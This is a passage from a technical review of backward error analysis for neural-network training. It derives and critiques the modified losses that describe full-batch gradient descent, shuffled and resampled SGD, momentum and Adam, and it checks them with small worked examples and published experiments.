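A much larger step can increase the imbalance, whereas the modified flow would shrink it. At h = 0.18, the first step from the same point multiplies the imbalance by 1 − h²r² = −1.74, so its size grows by 74%. In this model, larger steps lead to flatter minima only if h|rx| stays below √2.

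Large steps can also balance the factors very effectively. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) studies the matrix version of the problem, which approximates a matrix by a product of two others. With a sufficiently large step, the difference between the two factors shrinks a great deal, even if the run starts close to an unbalanced minimum. In the two-parameter case, Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, traces this to persistent oscillation, which a small-step expansion cannot describe. The residual keeps changing sign without settling at zero, and each swing reduces the imbalance further.

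Barrett and Dherin also added the penalty to the loss explicitly, giving E(1 + μ(a² + b²)x²), and followed the gradient flow of this new loss with tiny steps. They started from (2.8, 3.5) with μ = 0.5, which is the implicit penalty for a step size of 1, forty times the step size above. Gradient descent would diverge at once with such a large step, but the explicitly penalised flow reached the flattest part of the valley. The experiment separates the effect of the penalty from the other effects of a large step.

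Their claim about test error in this model is less convincing. They report that a stronger explicit penalty gives smaller errors on a second data point, x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, and attribute this to flatter minima. But every point on the valley floor has ab = 0.6 and predicts 0.3 for that input, so any difference must come from runs that had not quite reached the floor.

### The same law in a larger network

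Many networks contain copies of this two-parameter structure. If a hidden unit uses the ReLU function, multiplying its incoming weights (including the bias) by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Kunin and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves a quantity for each such symmetry. For the ReLU unit, this quantity is the difference between the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights.

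Under the modified loss this difference drifts. Without weight decay, its total change is

h ∫ (‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²) dt,

where g₁ and g₂ are the parts of the loss gradient that belong to the two groups of weights. Kunin and colleagues tested the formula, with a term for weight decay, on VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers, and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. They trained for 100 passes through the data with a step size of 0.1 and mini-batches of 256. The predicted curves matched the measured ones almost perfectly.

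That is strong evidence that finite steps break conservation laws in a network of realistic design, but it supports the modified loss less than it seems to. The symmetry makes the first-order change in the conserved quantity vanish for any gradient step, just as the cross terms cancelled in the valley. Without weight decay, the quantity therefore changes by exactly h²(‖g₁‖² − ‖g₂‖²) per step, whatever the step size. The integral is a smooth version of the sum of these changes, and the researchers computed it from gradients recorded during training. So the formula can hold even if the modified flow fails to track the individual weights.

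The drift also does not always lead to balance. It does in the valley, because the smaller parameter always has the larger gradient. But Kunin and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the sign of the integral in a real network, and their measured curves have no simple pattern unless weight decay is strong.

### Why there is no second-order modified loss

The modified loss for gradient descent generally stops at E + hE₁. Unlike the modified energy of a symplectic integrator, it usually can't be extended to a series, E + hE₁ + h²E₂ + …, that describes the method more and more precisely.

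The second correction for explicit Euler is f₂ = ⅓f′f′f + (1/12)f″(f, f). With f = −∇E it becomes

f₂ = −⅓H²∇E − (1/12)∇³E(∇E, ∇E),

where ∇³E(∇E, ∇E) is the third derivative of the loss applied twice in the direction of the gradient. There is a natural candidate for a function behind these terms, the curvature along the gradient, ∇EᵀH∇E. Its gradient is

2H²∇E + ∇³E(∇E, ∇E).

The two terms come in a ratio of two to one, but f₂ contains them in a ratio of four to one. If we subtract the part that fits, we get

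f₂ = −(1/12)∇(∇EᵀH∇E) − (1/6)H²∇E.

So f₂ is the gradient of a function only if H²∇E is. The valley model with y = 0 and x = 1 shows that it need not be. There E = ½a²b², and the components of H²∇E are

ab⁶ + 6a³b⁴ + 2a⁵b² and a⁶b + 6a⁴b³ + 2a²b⁵.

If these were the slopes of one function, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. These two derivatives differ by 2ab(b⁴ − a⁴), which is zero only where a or b is zero or where a and b have equal magnitude.

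In general, the vector H²∇E passes this test exactly when H commutes with its own rate of change along the gradient, meaning that the two matrices give the same product in either order. A quadratic loss passes because its Hessian is constant. With a single parameter, both matrices are just numbers, which always commute, so every loss passes. In a curved valley, the directions of strong and weak curvature usually turn as the parameters move. The correction then has a circulating part, so it can't be the gradient of any function.

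Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, reach the same conclusion for gradient descent with momentum, which also carries forward part of each previous update. They describe the next-order term as "in general not a gradient". Setting the momentum coefficient in their formula to zero gives the ⅓ and 1/12 above.

This affects two passages in Barrett and Dherin's paper. An appendix derives a recursion for the higher corrections by assuming that they are all gradients, which already fails at order h². A remark in the main text applies Hairer and Lubich's theorem to conclude that, for small enough steps, gradient descent is exponentially close to the gradient flow of a suitably truncated equation. The theorem does guarantee that gradient descent is exponentially close to the solution of the truncated modified equation, but that equation is generally not a gradient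 flow once it includes f₂.

The main result, which uses one correction term and has an error of order h³ per step, still holds. But except for special losses, no further term added to E can reduce the error to order h⁴ at every starting point, because the flow of any modified loss lacks the circulating part. A modified loss can therefore describe gradient descent to first order in h, but for a typical loss it cannot do so to higher order.

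### The experiments of 2020

Barrett and Dherin tested their theory on networks that were small even by the standards of the time. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using six widths from 50 to 1,600 units per layer and seven step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. They discarded every network that failed to fit all the training images and compared the rest at the point in training where each had its best test accuracy.

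Networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients at that point and higher test accuracy. The loss surface around their trained weights was also flatter. They lost less accuracy than networks trained with small steps when the researchers added random noise to the weights, in some cases up to three times the size of the weights.

These results fit a gradient-norm penalty proportional to h, but other effects of a large step could also produce them. Many of the runs used mini-batches of 32 images, and the noise from these also has a stronger effect at larger step sizes. For networks of width 400, the researchers tested a range of batch sizes, including full-batch training, and found the same relation between test error and gradient size. They also compared networks after equal numbers of steps and after equal values of step size times number of steps. In both comparisons, larger steps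 went with smaller squared gradients relative to the loss, so the stopping point alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The results for width are harder to interpret. Barrett and Dherin write the penalty as λR, where λ = hm/4, R = ‖∇E‖²/m and m is the number of parameters. They therefore say that regularisation gets stronger as the network grows, and they find that R is smaller in wider networks. But m cancels in the product, so the penalty is (h/4)‖∇E‖² for a network of any size. R may be smaller in a wide network partly because the formula divides by more parameters. They defend this scaling on the grounds that λ correlates with test accuracy, but they also note that larger networks tend to have lower test error anyway.

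They repeated the step-size comparison with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. With mini-batches of 512 images and step sizes from 0.005 to 0.2, larger steps again led to smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. This extends the correlation to a more practical kind of network, but the same alternative explanations apply.

Unlike the two-parameter experiment, these network experiments do not directly test whether the parameters follow the modified flow. *On a continuous time model of gradient descent dynamics and instability* later made that comparison for neural networks. The modified flow was closer to gradient descent than the flow of E was, but a substantial gap remained.

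In the last experiment, Barrett and Dherin intervened by training ResNet-18 on E + μ‖∇E‖², where they could choose the coefficient μ independently of the step size. Test accuracy rose by more than 12 percentage points, so a penalty of this form can lead training to a much better network.

The run with an explicit penalty doesn't show how much the implicit penalty contributes in ordinary training, where the coefficient is fixed at h/4. The paper presents the run as an initial demonstration. An explicit penalty can also change the sharpness at which a network trains, which confounds the comparison at the edge of stability. A more direct test would be to train one network with a large step h and another with a much smaller step plus an explicit penalty of about (h/4)‖∇E‖², then compare where they end up. Both would use the full batch and train for the same total time, measured as step size times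 number of steps.

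## Mini-batch training, where the minimum itself can move

Full-batch training leaves the minima of E in place, but mini-batch training may not. At a minimum of E, the gradients of the separate batches add up to zero, but each may still be large, and the program takes a step for each batch in turn.

Mini-batch training, also called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), usually samples without replacement, so each example is used exactly once per pass through the data, or epoch. At the start of each epoch, the program shuffles the examples and splits them into m batches of B examples each. It then takes one gradient step per batch. Eₖ denotes the loss on batch k and Hₖ denotes its Hessian, so E is the average of the Eₖ.

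### One epoch to second order

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, work out where an epoch leads on average. The step on batch j uses the gradient at the point that the earlier steps have reached. Those steps have moved the parameters by about −h times the sum of their gradients, which changes the gradient of batch j by Hⱼ times that movement. Adding up all m steps gives

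θₘ = θ₀ − mh∇E + h² Σ Hⱼ∇Eₖ + terms of order (mh)³,

where the sum runs over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j, and everything on the right is evaluated at θ₀. Only the sum depends on the order of the batches.

To average over orders, pair each order with its reverse. If k comes before j in one, it comes after j in the other, so the two sums together contain every Hⱼ∇Eₖ with j ≠ k exactly once. The average is half of that total:

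½ Σⱼ≠ₖ Hⱼ∇Eₖ = ½m²H∇E − ½ Σⱼ Hⱼ∇Eⱼ.

The gradient flow of E, followed for a time mh, also contains the term ½m²h²H∇E, so this part needs no correction. The other part is the discretisation effect. In the flow, each batch's gradient changes with all the movement, including the movement that batch causes. In an epoch, it changes only with the movement caused by the other batches, because it is held fixed during the batch's own step.

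A penalty can account for the missing response. Since Hⱼ∇Eⱼ is the gradient of ½‖∇Eⱼ‖², the modified loss is

Ẽ = E + (h/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Eₖ‖².

The average end point of one epoch differs from the flow of Ẽ by terms of order (mh)³. The average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

Ẽ = E + (h/4)‖∇E‖² + (h/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Eₖ − ∇E‖².

The first penalty also appears in full-batch training. The second measures how much the batch gradients differ from one another. If some setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero there, so both penalties are zero too. Smith and colleagues point out that E and Ẽ then share their global minima. When no setting fits every example, the second penalty usually has a nonzero gradient at the minimum of E, so the minimum of Ẽ lies elsewhere.

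### Two batches that no parameter fits

Take a single parameter w and two batches, with

E₁ = (w − 1)²/2 and E₂ = 3(w + 1)²/2.

The first batch's loss is lowest at w = 1 and the second's at w = −1. The gradient of the average loss is 2w + 1, so the stated minimum is at w = −0.5, where the batch gradients of −1.5 and +1.5 cancel.

The disagreement penalty works out as (h/4)(w + 2)². It is smallest at w = −2, where both gradients equal −3. The batches agree perfectly at that point, although the loss is four times its minimum. The penalty therefore pulls w to the left, and the minimum of Ẽ is at

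w = −(1 + 2h)/(2 + 2.5h),

which is −0.533 for h = 0.1.

We can check this against the actual steps. A step on batch 1 replaces w by 0.9w + 0.1, and a step on batch 2 replaces it by 0.7w − 0.3. Taking batch 1 first gives 0.63w − 0.23 after an epoch, and taking batch 2 first gives 0.63w − 0.17. The average of the two is 0.63w − 0.20, which leaves w unchanged at −0.541. Full-batch training with the same step size goes to exactly −0.5. The modified loss predicts about four fifths of the shift from −0.5 to −0.541.

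The shift arises because batch 2 has three times the curvature of batch 1. Starting from −0.5, a step on batch 1 moves w right by 0.15, and the following step on batch 2 then moves it 0.045 further left than the same step would from −0.5. In the opposite order, the second step, on batch 1, moves w only 0.015 further right. The two orders end at −0.545 and −0.485, which average −0.515.

An individual run does not settle at −0.541. If the program reshuffles every epoch, the end-of-epoch values have a standard deviation of 0.039, nearly as large as the shift. At h = 0.01 the shift is about three and a half times the standard deviation. If the program keeps the same order in every epoch, the run converges to either −0.622 or −0.459, depending on which batch comes first.

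### Sampling with replacement

A program can also draw each batch afresh from the whole dataset, so that some examples appear twice in an epoch and others not at all. Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, analyse this method for batches of one example. Their modified equation is a stochastic differential equation, in which a random push acts on θ at every moment:

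dθ = −∇(E + (h/4)‖∇E‖²) dt + √(hΣ) dW.

Here dW is the increment of a continuous random walk, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients. The equation approximates averages over many runs, not individual runs, with an error of order h² over a fixed time. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (2018) develops more general versions of the approximation theorems. Di Giovacchino and colleagues derive the same equation for any method whose random step equals the gradient step on average, such as one that updates a randomly chosen coordinate.

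The deterministic part contains only the full-batch penalty, which cannot move a minimum. Differences between examples instead set the size of the noise. In the two-batch example, Σ is (w + 2)², the same expression that acts as a penalty under shuffling.

| Method, h = 0.1 | Average of w in the long run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | −0.500 | 0 |
| Batches drawn with replacement | −0.500 | 0.254 |
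| Batches reshuffled each epoch (end of epoch) | −0.541 | 0.039 |

Shuffling greatly reduces the noise but introduces a small bias. Sampling with replacement gives an average of exactly −0.5 only because these losses are quadratic. With other losses, the noise itself can shift the average, because the mean gradient over a spread of points differs from the gradient at their mean.

Li and colleagues tested their equation on x², split into (x − 1)² − 1 and (x + 1)² − 1. With h = 0.005, the mean and spread of 5,000 runs agreed well with the prediction. The equation also predicts that noise takes over from descent at about step 264 for a start at x = 1. Shuffling would not move the minimum in this example, because the two halves have equal curvature and their gradients differ by the same amount everywhere.

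### A known order of batches

The average over orders hides an effect that a single run does feel. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis*, takes one step on E₁ and then one on E₂. Counting the pair of steps as a time h, the modified equation is

θ′ = −∇(E₁ + E₂ + (h/4)‖∇E₁‖² + (h/4)‖∇E₂‖²) + (h/2)(H₂∇E₁ − H₁∇E₂).

H₂∇E₁ − H₁∇E₂ is the Lie bracket of the two gradients. It is zero everywhere only if following one gradient flow and then the other gives the same result in either order. Swapping the batches reverses its sign, so it cancels when Smith and colleagues average over batch orders. In the example above it equals −6 everywhere, which shifts w by 0.03 each epoch, left or right depending on the batch order.

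With several parameters, the bracket is usually not the gradient of any function. It passes the mixed-derivative test from the previous section only if the Hessians of the two batches commute, meaning H₂H₁ − H₁H₂ = 0. A run with a fixed batch order therefore has a modified equation but generally no modified loss.

Rosca and Deisenroth (2023), in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent*, recover a modified loss by letting it depend on the parameters θ₀ at which the sequence starts. For batch 1 followed by batch 2 it is

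E + (h/2)‖∇E‖² − (h/2) ∇E₂(θ)·∇E₁(θ₀),

where E is again the average of the two. The last term favours parameters at which the second gradient lines up with the first. From w = −0.5 at h = 0.1, the flow of this loss ends at −0.536, where the actual steps reach −0.545. For the reverse order it gives −0.488, and the steps reach −0.485.

This describes two steps well, but it is an objective only in a weak sense. The construction only has to match the displacement from one starting point, and Rosca and Deisenroth note that many flows do so equally well. The next pair of steps needs a new function, so the run has no single minimum to approach.

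### When the batches are different tasks

Dherin's two losses can belong to different tasks, as in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and often gets worse at the earlier ones (catastrophic forgetting). Dherin conjectures that a non-zero Lie bracket may contribute to this forgetting, since it can push training away from the flat regions that the two penalties favour. The paper contains no experiments on this.

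The bracket cannot be the whole cause of forgetting. If the second loss is the exact negative of the first, the bracket is zero, yet every step on the second task undoes progress on the first. This direct forgetting also remains as h goes to zero, while the bracket term disappears.

In multitask learning, the program instead takes one step on a weighted sum αE₁ + βE₂. Expanding the full-batch penalty for this sum produces the product

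(hαβ/2) ∇E₁·∇E₂,

computed over the parameters that the tasks share. Dherin calls this the conflict term, because it is lowest where the task gradients point in opposite directions, and other researchers have improved multitask training by preventing such conflicts. But the product is only one part of a squared length that can never be negative. The complete penalty is lowest where the weighted gradients cancel, as they do at every minimum of the joint loss, so it creates no new compromise between the tasks. If each batch contains a single task and the program shuffles the batches, the product drops out of the average modified loss altogether, because Σ‖∇Eₖ‖² contains no products between batches.

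### Long epochs

The derivation drops terms of order (mh)³, so it needs the step size times the number of batches to be small. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation", since m is usually large. The two-batch example shows what can go wrong. Let the dataset contain equal numbers of copies of the two batches, shuffled together, and keep h = 0.1. The modified loss is the same however many copies there are, but the exact average at the end of an epoch is not:

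| Batches per epoch, m | mh | Modified loss | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.533 | −0.541 |
| 10 | 1 | −0.533 | −0.528 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.533 | −0.504 |

With 100 batches, the shift nearly disappears. Each step reduces the influence of earlier steps by about a fifth, so the final position depends mostly on the last dozen or so steps. In a long epoch, the batches used in those steps are almost independent draws, and the run behaves as it would under sampling with replacement.

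Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, finds the same pattern in a general analysis. The analysis still requires mh times the gradient to be small, but allows mh times the Hessian to be large. In directions of high curvature, the average run follows SGD with replacement. In flat directions, the average run also reduces the variance of the gradients. When mh times the Hessian is small in every direction, the analysis recovers the penalty of Smith and colleagues.

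The minimum's shift across a steep valley, as in the two-batch example, may therefore be negligible in a long epoch. The disagreement penalty can still act along the valley floor, where the curvature is close to zero and training can end at different minima. Beneventano also applies the result to saddle points. The gradient of E is zero there, but the slope of the disagreement penalty usually isn't, so even the average run drifts away. SGD with replacement, by contrast, needs noise to escape.

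mh ranges from 0.004 to 470 in the published training recipes that Beneventano lists for image classifiers. The smallest value comes from batches of 4,096 images with a step size of 0.0003, and the largest comes from training on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs) with batches of 256 and a step size of 0.1. Most of these recipes also use momentum, which makes the effective step about ten times larger.

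### Batch size

Smith and colleagues next average over the ways of dividing N examples into batches. The expected disagreement penalty becomes

((N − B)/(N − 1)) · (h/4B) · Γ,

where Γ is the average squared distance between the gradient of a single example and ∇E. When the dataset is much larger than a batch, the strength of this penalty is proportional to h/B. Doubling the batch size and the step size together leaves it unchanged. As long as the disagreement term outweighs the full-batch penalty, this agrees with a rule that practitioners already used, the linear scaling rule.

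In their experiments, different batch sizes did reach similar test accuracy when h/B was the same, if the batches were not too large. But an older theory, which attributes the benefit of small batches to random noise, also predicts a dependence on h/B.

To separate the two explanations, one experiment took n steps of size α on each batch before moving to the next. The noise theory predicts that the benefit should depend on the total step nα, while the penalty in the modified loss is proportional to α alone. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, test accuracy depended on α and not on nα. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy fell from 93.5% with one step per batch to 88.8% with sixteen, because α had to be smaller to keep training stable. Both results favour the finite-step explanation, at least for these networks.

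### Putting the penalty in by hand

The same paper reports an experiment close to the direct test proposed at the end of the previous section, but with mini-batches instead of the full batch. Smith and colleagues trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32, without momentum or batch normalisation. With the ordinary loss, test accuracy was highest at a step size of about 0.016. They then fixed the step size at an eighth of that and added the penalty explicitly, with a coefficient λ in place of h. Test accuracy was highest at λ = 0.016, the same value as the best step size with the ordinary loss.

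The explicit penalty also removed most of the advantage of large steps. The best step size for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy without the penalty, but the two were the same with it.

This match is impressive, but on Fashion-MNIST the best λ was eight times the best step size. On CIFAR-10 an epoch had about 1,560 batches, so mh was about 24 at the best step size, far outside the range the proof covers. The experiment also compared accuracies, not final parameters. Both kinds of run had the same number of epochs, so the runs with small steps had less total training time (step size times number of steps) and may not have converged.

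In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tried to match the accuracy of mini-batch training using full-batch training. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 95.70% with batches of 128, but 75.42% with the full batch and the same settings. A gentler schedule with ten times as many epochs raised the full-batch result to 87.36%, and limiting the length of each gradient raised it to 93.85%. Adding the mini-batch gradient penalty and doubling the step size brought it to 95.54%, and computing the penalty on blocks of 32 images gave 95.68%.

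Longer training and shorter steps closed most of the gap, and the penalty then closed the rest. The penalty's coefficient followed the full-batch step size, which peaked at 0.8, while the mini-batch run's step size peaked at 0.1, so the result doesn't show that ordinary mini-batch training has an implicit penalty of that strength. Geiping and colleagues also drew mini-batches with replacement and again got 95.70%. If the disagreement penalty specific to shuffling matters for accuracy, then noise must have helped by a similar amount here.

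Evidence from more datasets comes from Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*. They trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128 and of 5,120, and then with the large batches plus a penalty on the gradients of blocks of 128. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Small batches | Large batches | Large batches with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
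| CIFAR-10 | 92.33 | 90.00 | 91.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.01 | 66.45 | 70.22 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.64 | 27.71 | 37.78 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.69 | 90.37 | 92.77 |

The penalty recovered between 72% and 85% of the difference. When Novack and colleagues computed it on blocks of 2,560 images, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 64.23%, lower than with no penalty. On blocks that large, the disagreement is small and the full-batch penalty makes up most of what remains, so the benefit seems to come from the disagreement term. They tuned the coefficient separately for each case, so their results support the form of the penalty but do not test its predicted size, h/4.

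They also tried methods that change only the length of each large-batch step. Some of these nearly matched small batches on CIFAR-10, but none did on CIFAR-100. Success on CIFAR-10 alone is therefore weak evidence for an explanation of why small batches help.

### Graphs, where sampling also changes the loss

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as products in a shop, partly from information about their neighbours. If a batch contains only some of the nodes, their links to the rest are missing, and the network computes different outputs. The average of the batch losses therefore differs from the loss on the full graph. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Vaysse and colleagues, 2026) shows that the derivation of Smith and colleagues still applies, with this average in place of E. Both the missing links and the disagreement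 penalty make training depart from the full-graph loss.

To separate the effects, they divided the nodes of a large product graph into random batches and either took a step after each batch or added up the gradients for a single step. When the gradients are added up, the missing links are still missing, but the disagreement penalty is gone. With plain SGD, test accuracy was 72.0% on the full graph, 70.9% with the gradients added up and 77.7% with separate steps. With the optimiser Adam, the figures were 80.1%, 83.0% and 83.2%, so taking separate steps was hardly better than adding up the gradients.

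The SGD result is consistent with the idea that the disagreement penalty helps, but separate steps also give the optimiser several updates per epoch instead of one, which may explain part of the gain. Wang and colleagues also compared random batches with methods that keep neighbouring nodes together. Random batches had by far the lowest gradient variance at the start of training and gave the best accuracy on three large graphs. Wang and colleagues cite the low variance as a reason for this success, but low variance also means a weaker disagreement penalty, which they credit for the gain from separate steps. Both explanations could be right if a moderate penalty works best, but the team measured the variance only at random starting parameters and did not vary the penalty's strength on its own.

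## Momentum, Adam and Lion, whose implicit terms differ

Developers train most large networks with optimisers that use gradients from earlier steps as well as the current one, so two runs can reach the same point and take different steps from it. This makes it harder to describe training with a modified loss, which has only one gradient at each point.

### The update rules

Write g for the current gradient. Heavy-ball momentum keeps a running sum m of gradients and multiplies the old sum by β, often 0.9, before adding the new one:

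m ← βm + g, θ ← θ − hm.

If the gradient g stays constant, m grows to g/(1 − β), so the effective step size is s = h/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, each step is ten times as long as a plain gradient step.

RMSProp adjusts the step for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average ν of the squared gradient and divides by the square root:

ν ← ρν + (1 − ρ)g², θ ← θ − hg/√(ν + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When a parameter's gradient is steady, √ν is close to |g|, so the parameter moves by about h whatever the size of its gradient.

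Adam combines the two ideas by dividing a running average of gradients, with averaging parameter β, by the square root of RMSProp's average. It also rescales both averages early in training, because they start at zero. At the standard settings, β = 0.9 and ρ = 0.999, the first average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the second roughly the last 1,000. AdamW, a common choice for large language models, adds weight decay, which multiplies every parameter by 1 − hλ at each step, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

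Lion, found by an evolutionary search in 2023, keeps a running average of gradients but not of their squares. It blends this average with the current gradient and uses only the sign of the result. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves up or down by exactly h.

### Removing the memory from momentum

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *How Memory in Optimization Algorithms Implicitly Modifies the Loss*, turn an optimiser with memory into one without it. They replace every past position in the update with the current one, then add a correction for the error this causes.

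For heavy-ball momentum, the update subtracts h times the sum of all past gradients, with weight βᵏ on the gradient from k steps ago. After the first few steps, the parameters move by about −s∇E per step, so k steps ago they were near θ + ks∇E. The gradient there was about

∇E + ksH∇E,

where H is the Hessian. The weights βᵏ add up to 1/(1 − β), and the products kβᵏ add up to β/(1 − β)². The whole update is therefore

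−s∇E − s²(β/(1 − β))H∇E.

Since H∇E is the gradient of ½‖∇E‖², this is a plain gradient step of size s on the loss

E + (hβ/(2(1 − β)²))‖∇E‖².

The result is still a discrete step, and a plain step of size s brings its own penalty of (s/4)‖∇E‖². Adding the two gives the modified loss for the smooth flow,

Ẽ = E + (s/4)((1 + β)/(1 − β))‖∇E‖²,

which agrees with earlier derivations by Kovachki and Stuart and by Ghosh and colleagues.

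At β = 0.9, the penalty has a coefficient of 47.5h, of which 45h comes from memory and 2.5h from the finite step. Plain gradient descent with the same effective step size, 10h, has only the 2.5h, so momentum makes the penalty 19 times as strong.

The extra term arises because each update includes older gradients. On the way down a valley wall, those gradients come from higher up, where the slope was steeper, so they speed up the descent. The effect is largest where the wall curves most.

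With shuffled mini-batches, memory also adds a penalty on the disagreement between batch gradients, with coefficient hβ/(2(1 − β)(1 + β)). At β = 0.9 this is about 2.4h, a nineteenth of the full-gradient term's coefficient of 45h. The disagreement term may still be larger, because batch gradients often differ from one another by much more than the length of their average. Like the penalty for plain mini-batch training, this penalty is an average over batch orders.

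### How far the momentum penalty reaches

A loss with one parameter, E = ½Sx², shows the accuracy of the approximation. Take β = 0.9 and hS = 0.001, so that sS = 0.01:

| | Decay exponent per step |
|---|---|
| Flow of E | 0.01000 |
| Plain gradient descent with step s | 0.01005 |
| Flow of the momentum modified loss | 0.01095 |
| Heavy-ball momentum | 0.01119 |

The modified loss accounts for about four fifths of the difference between momentum and the flow of E. But the step is tiny here, and the description does not extend much further. In the October 2026 version of *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, Cattaneo and Shigida find the exact limit. If no curvature exceeds S, and

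hS ≤ (1 − √β)²,

then momentum from its usual start, m = 0, is exactly gradient descent on a loss that may change from step to step but does not depend on the starting parameters. Above the limit, they construct a quadratic loss for which no rule without memory works from every start. One run arrives at the minimum with momentum left over and shoots past it. Another starts at the minimum and stays there. A rule that looks only at the current position cannot produce both.

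| β | Penalty, as a multiple of s/4 | Largest sS within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.0025 |

As β increases, the penalty's coefficient grows but the range of curvatures in which it applies shrinks. At β = 0.9, even at the edge of that range, the penalty speeds up the decay by only about a quarter. With h = 0.01, the range ends at a curvature of 0.26. Momentum converges on a quadratic for hS up to 2(1 + β), which is 3.8 here, so in most of its stable range it oscillates and no modified loss of this kind describes it.

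For full-batch training with a small enough h, momentum has a better modified loss than the smooth flow can provide. Cattaneo and Shigida prove that momentum is then exactly gradient descent on one fixed loss, provided m starts at the right value for the starting point. That loss has the same stationary points and minima as E. A run that starts from m = 0 approaches this behaviour exponentially fast, but the initial mismatch can leave a lasting difference in position of order h.

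The next term of this loss is a multiple of ∇EᵀH∇E. Its gradient contains H²∇E and the third-derivative term in a ratio of two to one, as the memory correction does. The ratio differs from two to one only when we replace the discrete steps with a smooth path. Momentum is therefore gradient descent on a modified loss at every order in h, but gradient flow on a modified loss only at first order.

### The correction for Adam and RMSProp

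Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida (2024), in *On the Implicit Bias of Adam*, carry out the same kind of analysis for Adam, with RMSProp as the case β = 0. Let gⱼ be the slope of E with respect to parameter j. After the early rescaling has died away, full-batch Adam follows

θⱼ′ = −(gⱼ + cⱼ ∂ⱼN)/√(gⱼ² + ε),

where ∂ⱼ is the derivative with respect to parameter j and

N = Σᵢ √(gᵢ² + ε),

cⱼ = (h/2)[(1 + β)/(1 − β) − ((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) · gⱼ²/(gⱼ² + ε)].

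Over a fixed training time, the error is of order h². When ε is small, N is close to the one-norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its components, whereas gradient descent penalises the gradient's squared length.

A positive cⱼ penalises N. A negative one rewards it, so the term works against small gradients, which Cattaneo and colleagues call anti-regularisation. While the gradients are much larger than √ε, the sign depends only on the two averaging parameters:

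| | β | ρ | cⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSProp | 0 | 0.999 | −999h |
| Adam, standard settings | 0.9 | 0.999 | −990h |
| Adam, shorter average of squares | 0.9 | 0.95 | −10h |
| Adam, equal averages | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Adam, β larger than ρ | 0.95 | 0.9 | +10h |

The last row is unusual in practice, and Adam diverges when β is much larger than ρ.

The sign comes from the delay in each average. When gradients shrink during descent, both averages are too large because they still include earlier, larger gradients. A numerator that is too large lengthens the step, as with momentum, while a denominator that is too large shortens it. The average with the longer memory has the greater effect, and in Adam this is usually the denominator.

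Late in training, gradients may become so small that ε dominates the denominator. At the standard settings, cⱼ turns positive when |gⱼ| falls below about a tenth of √ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸ this is a gradient of about 10⁻⁵. If all gradients are far below √ε, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like heavy-ball momentum with effective step size h/√ε. The correction is then the momentum penalty on the squared gradient, including the factor of 19. A larger ε brings this change forward. (These formulas put ε inside the square root, as some software does. Other versions add it outside, which Cattaneo and colleagues found made no qualitative difference.)

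### When the correction is too large

On E = ½Sx², with ε negligible, the uncorrected equation moves x towards zero at speed 1, or h per step. The correction changes the speed to

1 − 990h/|x|.

At x = 1 and h = 0.0001, this predicts that Adam moves about 10% more slowly. At h = 0.001, a common step size, it predicts a 99% slowdown, which is far too large for a first-order correction to be reliable.

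Adam does not stop at |x| = 990h, although the predicted motion does. If x stayed there, the average of squared gradients would settle at the current squared gradient, and the speed would return to h per step. This false resting point, like those in earlier sections, comes from truncating the series.

The correction is small only if a parameter's gradient changes little over the last 1,000 steps, during which the parameter may move by up to 1,000h. Cattaneo and colleagues also point out that their error bound grows without limit as ε goes to zero. As far as the proof shows, the approximation may hold only at step sizes too small to be useful when ε is very small.

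### A modified loss or a modified direction

While all gradients are well above √ε, every cⱼ has the same value c, and the equation becomes

θⱼ′ = −∂ⱼẼ/|gⱼ|, with Ẽ = E + c‖∇E‖₁.

Here ‖∇E‖₁ is the one-norm. Along this path, Ẽ changes at the rate −Σⱼ (∂ⱼẼ)²/|gⱼ|, so it never rises, and in that limited sense it is a modified loss. But the path is not the gradient flow of Ẽ, because the equation divides each slope by a different number. This division, called preconditioning, can turn the path well away from the direction of steepest descent.

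Even the limited sense fails when some gradients are above √ε and others are below it. The coefficients cⱼ then differ between parameters, and may differ in sign. The terms cⱼ∂ⱼN are then, in general, not the slopes of any single function, so Adam's modified direction does not come from a modified loss.

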